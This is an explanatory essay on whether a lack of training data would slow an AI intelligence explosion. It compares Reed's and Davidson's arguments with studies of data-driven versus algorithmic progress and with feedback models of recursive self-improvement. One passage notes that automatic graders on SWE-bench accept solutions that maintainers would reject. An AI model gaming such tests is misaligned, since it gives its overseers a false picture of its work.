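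Automated laboratories shorten the gaps between experiments because robots can work at night and a program can plan the next batch as soon as results arrive. In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that their A-Lab, run largely by robots, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new and that the automatic analysis of X-ray measurements had misidentified many of the products. Although the robots worked quickly, reliable checking still required experts.

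In February 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. Over six rounds they tried more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method, though the companies tested only one protein and measured the result themselves. Because each round included thousands of mixtures, the system could learn a lot from very few rounds. Automation did not speed up the chemical reactions, however, and it would save a much smaller share of the time in a study of ageing in mice, where researchers would still have to wait for the mice to age.

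### From short tasks to long ones

A model that learns short tasks well can often do longer ones without practising them. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing a task with

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% reliability this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 690. As with robots, a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but their experiments also show where the formula fails. They gave language models a plan and all the necessary facts, so that the models only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did.

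Developers can also build long practice tasks from short ones. In *h1* (2025), Motwani and colleagues joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer became a number in the next problem. They trained a small model on longer and longer chains and rewarded it only for the final answer, so no one had to write new long problems or score individual steps. The model's accuracy on harder problems it had not trained on, including some from competitions, rose by up to a factor of about two. The tests were still mathematics questions that take a person minutes or hours, so the result is encouraging evidence about long chains of reasoning but weak evidence about projects that last for months.

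Programs can finish some long tasks faster than people can, which reduces t directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to divide work among up to 100 copies of itself. The company says this let the model finish some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single copy. A developer can also save a software project halfway through and have the model practise only the second half, because a computer can restore the files exactly.

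None of this helps when a task is long because its results take a long time to arrive. An AI system might write a year's worth of software in a day, but if its job is to keep a shop's customers for a year, it has to wait a year to find out whether they came back. It can practise on simulated customers or watch how many return after a month, but the developer can trust either substitute only after comparing it with what real customers did over a full year.

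## Would a shortage of experience slow an intelligence explosion?

AI research can avoid much of this waiting, because an AI system can test many software ideas on a computer and see the results within hours or days. Some researchers therefore expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips grows slowly. The result could be superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people in almost every field.

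Two articles from 2026 disagree about how much a lack of data would hinder an intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that AI systems would have to work throughout the economy before they could become good at most things. Tom Davidson, a research fellow at Forethought, argues that missing data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

### Reed's argument

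Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would soon follow. He points out that current systems are uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at noughts and crosses, which would be strange if models were simply becoming more intelligent in general. Reed concludes that they become good at whatever they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company where an engineer spends about a week building an RL environment that corrects a single weakness in a frontier model.

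Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. The internet contains plenty of advice about running a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing it. Programming is an exception because a program is itself text. For most other work, Reed compares training on internet text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

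Better sample efficiency would not solve this, because even a perfect learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed is fairly confident, for instance, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war. The frames of the falling apple didn't contain the answer either.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't supply the missing data. One is that a system in a data centre can't measure its improvement at a task unless it can try the task for real. Otherwise it has to rely on tests, which may reward the wrong thing. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the programming test SWE-bench. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

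His other reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some data is created only by dealing with other people. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so a simulator can't supply the answer. Reed, who traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, concludes that wide deployment has to come before superintelligence in most fields. He thinks this applies even to the search for a better learning algorithm, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which algorithm is best.

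The argument is strongest for work in which success depends on how other people respond. It is weaker where descriptions are useful, since people learn a lot from textbooks before they practise. Existing data may also contain more than anyone has found in it, as a reader on the forum LessWrong argued in reply to bturtel, whose argument resembles Reed's. Nobody has combined everything in humanity's records, so an AI system might get somewhat beyond human knowledge in every field before it needed new data. Reed describes his claim about missing data as partly a guess.

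### Davidson's three phases

Davidson's Forethought article considers separately how a lack of data could affect three phases of AI progress:

| Phase | Where data could fall short | What Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Quantity and quality of text; coverage of research skills | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Coverage of newly invented techniques; quality above the level of human experts | Slower progress, but probably by less than a factor of two |
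| Spread through the economy | Coverage of most jobs | AI learns most work in competitive industries within about a year |

He largely agrees with the sceptics about the first phase. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers at work or build environments for most of the tasks in AI research.

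He dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He expects these systems to be much faster and more numerous than people, but still to need more data than people do to learn anything new. He calls the resulting problem the paradigm tax.

Models learned today's techniques from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI systems invented something as important as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, no such material about it would exist. A few papers by the inventors would not be enough for an inefficient learner. AI systems might therefore match people at using old techniques but fall behind at using their own inventions. A company could generate a large and varied set of examples or improve how its models learn, but either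 would take time and effort that researchers today don't need to spend.

A second problem is that much of today's best data comes from people. Developers filter out bad text and pay experts for demonstrations, which brings the data closer to the best that people can produce. To go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any person could. One way is to have a model think about a problem for a long time and then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson thinks this would work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and human experts already build environments for tasks they can check but not solve. He also notes that data in many areas is already close to the human limit. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the limit probably has little effect.

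### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Davidson's optimism about the last phase depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained for AI research probably wouldn't know how to run a warehouse. But if human or AI researchers found an algorithm that learned from very few examples, Davidson expects that it would work for warehouses too. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

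AI companies could also look for transfer deliberately, which evolution could not. They could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar games, specialised accounting software and a few real jobs, and keep whatever worked. Davidson thinks that success across very different digital tasks would be strong evidence that an algorithm would also succeed at physical ones.

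His examples support part of this claim. The transformer's success shows that one design can work in many fields when each has plenty of data, but it doesn't show that an algorithm that needs little data in one field will need little in another. An algorithm learns from few examples by having a prior that suits the task, and a prior that suits programming might not suit negotiation. People are better evidence, because they learn many unrelated skills from limited experience. But evolution and childhood exposed them to a wide range of real problems, and Reed doubts that a data centre could reproduce that variety.

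### Slower steps and acceleration

Davidson argues that the paradigm tax and the loss of human examples would lengthen every step of an explosion by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the two steps would last 6 months and 1.5 months. The total would rise from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

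This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. Suppose each step would normally take a fraction q of the time of the step before, and the handicap grows by a factor g at every step. Progress then accelerates only if

q × g < 1

In Davidson's example, each step would normally take a quarter as long as the one before (q = 1/4), so the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to cancel the acceleration. If each step would normally take 80% as long as the one before, the handicap would have to grow by only 25% per step.

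The slowdown from a shortage of experience could shrink or grow over successive generations of AI. Davidson points out that every new technique starts with no human writing about it, so the tenth should be no harder for models to learn than the first. Once models learn efficiently enough to master new techniques from a few papers, the slowdown disappears. But each generation would have fewer human examples to check its work against. Small errors in judging what counts as good research could then accumulate, although experiments that keep real data have avoided model collapse.

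A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a more basic objection, that an explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and the latest ideas always have the least data. A footnote in Davidson's article partly addresses this. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, and thinks AI systems without human help could compensate by testing constantly and thinking for a long time. It is unknown how well this would work for research taste.

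### Recording people at work

After an intelligence explosion, AI would still need data about particular jobs. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience. The recordings would total 4,000 months, or about 333 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours, or eight 40-year careers. Covering 1,000 jobs this way would take a million people.

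This would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person. But a learner that needs 1,000 times as much experience would learn no more from it than a person learns in four months on the job. Davidson's estimate therefore depends on the explosion having already produced an efficient learning algorithm.

All the recordings would also cover the same four months. They would still include about 33 examples of an event that happens to each worker once in ten years. But if accountants recorded from May to August, none of the recordings would show the end-of-year accounts, or whether a decision made in June turned out well two years later. The project would have to run for longer to capture these.

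Recordings also leave out much of what people know. Reed told the news site Transformer that developers would need months of data to begin with, and that their first attempt would fail, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions. He expects such delays to add several years. Davidson accepts that AI would learn skills specific to one role more slowly, because it would have to follow the person in that role like an apprentice.

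### Whether companies would share their data

Workers may be willing to record their work when their employers are not. A company's know-how often protects it from competitors, and an AI company could sell that know-how to all of them. Businesses commonly insist that AI companies never train on their data.

Davidson expects most businesses that keep their data private to change their minds, because the data would become far more valuable. An AI company could offer more than a business would ever earn by keeping its data private, and could pay partly in its own shares. Alternatively, they could agree that a model trained on the data would work only for that business. This would protect the business's advantage but slow down learning, because the AI company couldn't combine data from many businesses. Davidson thinks that once one company in a competitive industry had adopted AI, the others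 would find it hard not to follow.

He also gives an example in which companies refuse to sell although everyone could gain. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. Each company would want at least $4 to sell, which adds up to $12, but there is only $9 to share. Two companies would not sell without the third either, because together they would get $1 instead of their current $2. An agreement among all three would solve this, but any of them could do better by leaving it.

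Refusal to share data probably matters less for common jobs than for rare knowledge. An AI company that wanted to record 1,000 accountants could find a few willing firms or hire the accountants itself. It could not do the same for the most advanced methods of making chips, which very few companies know. Davidson limits his forecast of one year to competitive industries. He doubts that the law would strongly limit data sharing, though he accepts that it could add real delay in heavily regulated industries. Reed thinks companies with valuable data have more power than they realise, and that AI companies may respond by running businesses of their own, one industry after another.

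### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extrapolate past improvements in AI software. If most of those improvements came from data that people supplied, automated researchers might not be able to continue the trend.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho's best guess is a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over six years, a tenfold annual reduction would compound to a factor of a million. Yet GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, so Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain so large a reduction.

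In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. Drawing on his experience as a practitioner rather than on measurements, he says that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect, and that the main ones, mid-training and RL with checkable answers, depend heavily on the right datasets.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* directly compares the gains from newer data and newer training recipes. The team trained small models on different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten mostly multiple-choice tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, using both would reduce it by a factor of 44. The measured reduction was about a factor of 15, so either the gains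 overlap or the measurements are noisy.

The result may not hold for frontier models. The largest runs used a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless information. Many changes to model design were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit this test could not measure. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web crawl, and developers can't keep improving a fixed collection forever by selecting from it.

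*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for fast progress. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that other known innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. For example, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP.

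Fogelson has said that the team does not claim that data explains the rest, though some readers took the result as evidence that it does. The study measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, which may barely reflect the benefits of better data, so its result has more to do with compute. If efficiency rose largely because developers kept building bigger models, it might rise much more slowly in an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

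*The data black hole at the center of AI*, by Patel, argues indirectly that data drives progress. Open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. Developers can train a model on another model's answers but can't see the training methods behind them, so Patel infers that the progress must come from data. However, a model trained on those answers can pick up an ability regardless of how the original model acquired it, even if the ability came from a new algorithm. The short lag shows that abilities are easy to copy, but it is only weak evidence about where they came from.

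Reed cites Ho and Millidge to support his view that efficiency gains came mainly from data, but Ho concludes that data and scale both matter and that neither fully explains the numbers. The podcast's article also mentions the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the work of improving datasets consisted of choosing some data, training a small model on it, and checking the score. This favours Davidson, because automated researchers could do the same work, which might speed up progress in data.

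### Has training become more sample-efficient?

Most of these estimates measure compute, so they do not answer this question. A cleaner dataset can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score without making the algorithm better at learning. Davidson writes that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, but the published figures are much better evidence of savings in compute than of savings in data.

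There is some evidence that small models are learning from less data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and estimates that compute efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. Because the model stays the same size, much of the saved compute probably comes from processing fewer tokens. In the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, ensembles and strong regularisation cut the data needed about tenfold but used much more compute. No developer has published a similar comparison for frontier pretraining.

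Davidson is unsure that training from scratch will match human efficiency. He puts more hope in learning within a prompt, which already needs far fewer examples. He expects this to require models to keep notes in an internal form richer than words, and perhaps a design change as large as the transformer. His other options are practice on synthetic data and a broad search for entirely new methods. Only one of these approaches has to succeed, but they could all fail for the same reason if Reed is right that researchers need real problems to test them on.

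### Can AI research supply its own data?

An AI company can study AI research without anyone's permission. If its models are bad at some part of the work, it can watch them fail, have other models write demonstrations and tests, and train on the results. Many experiments also produce a clear numerical result, such as the loss of a small model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how much of this work AI can already do. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, the same model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported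 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of this evidence comes from companies assessing their own products.

The evidence also suggests that AI is much better at some parts of research than others. Models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. This unevenness could limit the overall gain. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half.

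Reed emphasises the parts of AI research that are hard to check. He told Transformer that the work includes coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and that people learn these skills through experience. AI companies have more of this experience than anyone else, so they don't face the same problem as with warehouses or drones. But they have a limited number of large projects to learn from, and the effects of a bad decision may take months to show.

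### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Better AI raises the amount of effective research, which improves algorithms, which lead to better AI. For each link they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

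The first factor is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year. The last factor is about 6.5 when AI ability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

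Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if productivity rose fourfold over that range, that would be a gain of only about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold depends on how much of past progress would continue during an explosion. Using other estimates of annual progress in the same formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different results:

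| Annual software progress | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (small models, with data and size fixed) | About 36% |
| 3-fold (the value Cunningham and colleagues use) | About 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess, including better data) | About 7% |

The 9% gain would already be enough with Ho's figure, but AI would have to contribute about four times as much as it seems to now if the lowest figure is right. The lowest figure would be the best guide to an explosion if people supplied most of the data behind the faster rates and AI systems could not replace those people.

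The formula also clarifies the disagreement about data. If missing data makes all research harder by a fixed proportion, as Davidson expects, the elasticities stay the same and progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If better algorithms achieve less and less without new data, the last factor falls and acceleration can stop. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility but have no measurements to show how likely it is.

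### A lack of data or a lack of compute

Researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment. Running 1,000 times as many experiments takes about 1,000 times as much compute but no more data, so compute is the main limit on how many they can run.

Davidson thinks limited compute could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, though he doubts that limited data would. If algorithms improved only half as fast when training compute stopped growing, his estimate of the return to research would also halve. Research reviewed in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculated that accounting for limited compute would cut the return to about a third, below the level needed for acceleration.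 They proposed measuring the effect directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

The two limits are still connected, because most remedies for missing data use compute. Having models think longer to produce better examples, generating material about a new technique and searching for new learning methods would compete with experiments for the same chips. If the share of compute that AI companies use to make data rose from about 20% (the guess cited earlier) to 60% of a fixed stock, the compute left for everything else would halve. A shortage of data could then slow progress even if researchers noticed only a shortage of chips.

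### Where the predictions differ

Reed and Davidson could both be right, but about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, and they consider this the more likely outcome in the near term. They also say a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that would quickly spread the gains to other fields, which is essentially Davidson's scenario.

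| Question | Reed | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| How well would a learning method developed on digital tasks do in unfamiliar work? | Poorly, until it had practised on real problems | About as well as a person, with a similar amount of data |
| Which comes first in most industries? | Wide deployment, then superhuman skill | An efficient learner, then a few months of data collection |
| What happens to test scores once AI automates its own research? | They rise much faster than performance outside the laboratory | Companies measure the gap and work to close it |
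| How much delay does a lack of data cause? | Several years or more | Probably less than a doubling of the explosion's length, then about a year for most work in competitive industries |

Some of these predictions could be tested before an intelligence explosion. For example, a developer could take a learning method designed for programming and mathematics and measure how much experience it needs to learn to use an obscure, unfamiliar government computer system. GPT-6 Astra's near-human efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 games supports Davidson's view, but only modestly, because those games are so simple.

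Spending on expert data is another sign to watch. AI companies still buy demonstrations and environments for one skill after another, as Reed would expect. This doesn't count heavily against Davidson, whose claim concerns algorithms that nobody has invented yet. His account would become much more plausible if the cost of teaching a model each new skill fell sharply as AI took over more of the research. If AI research sped up and that cost stayed the same, that would suggest Reed is right.
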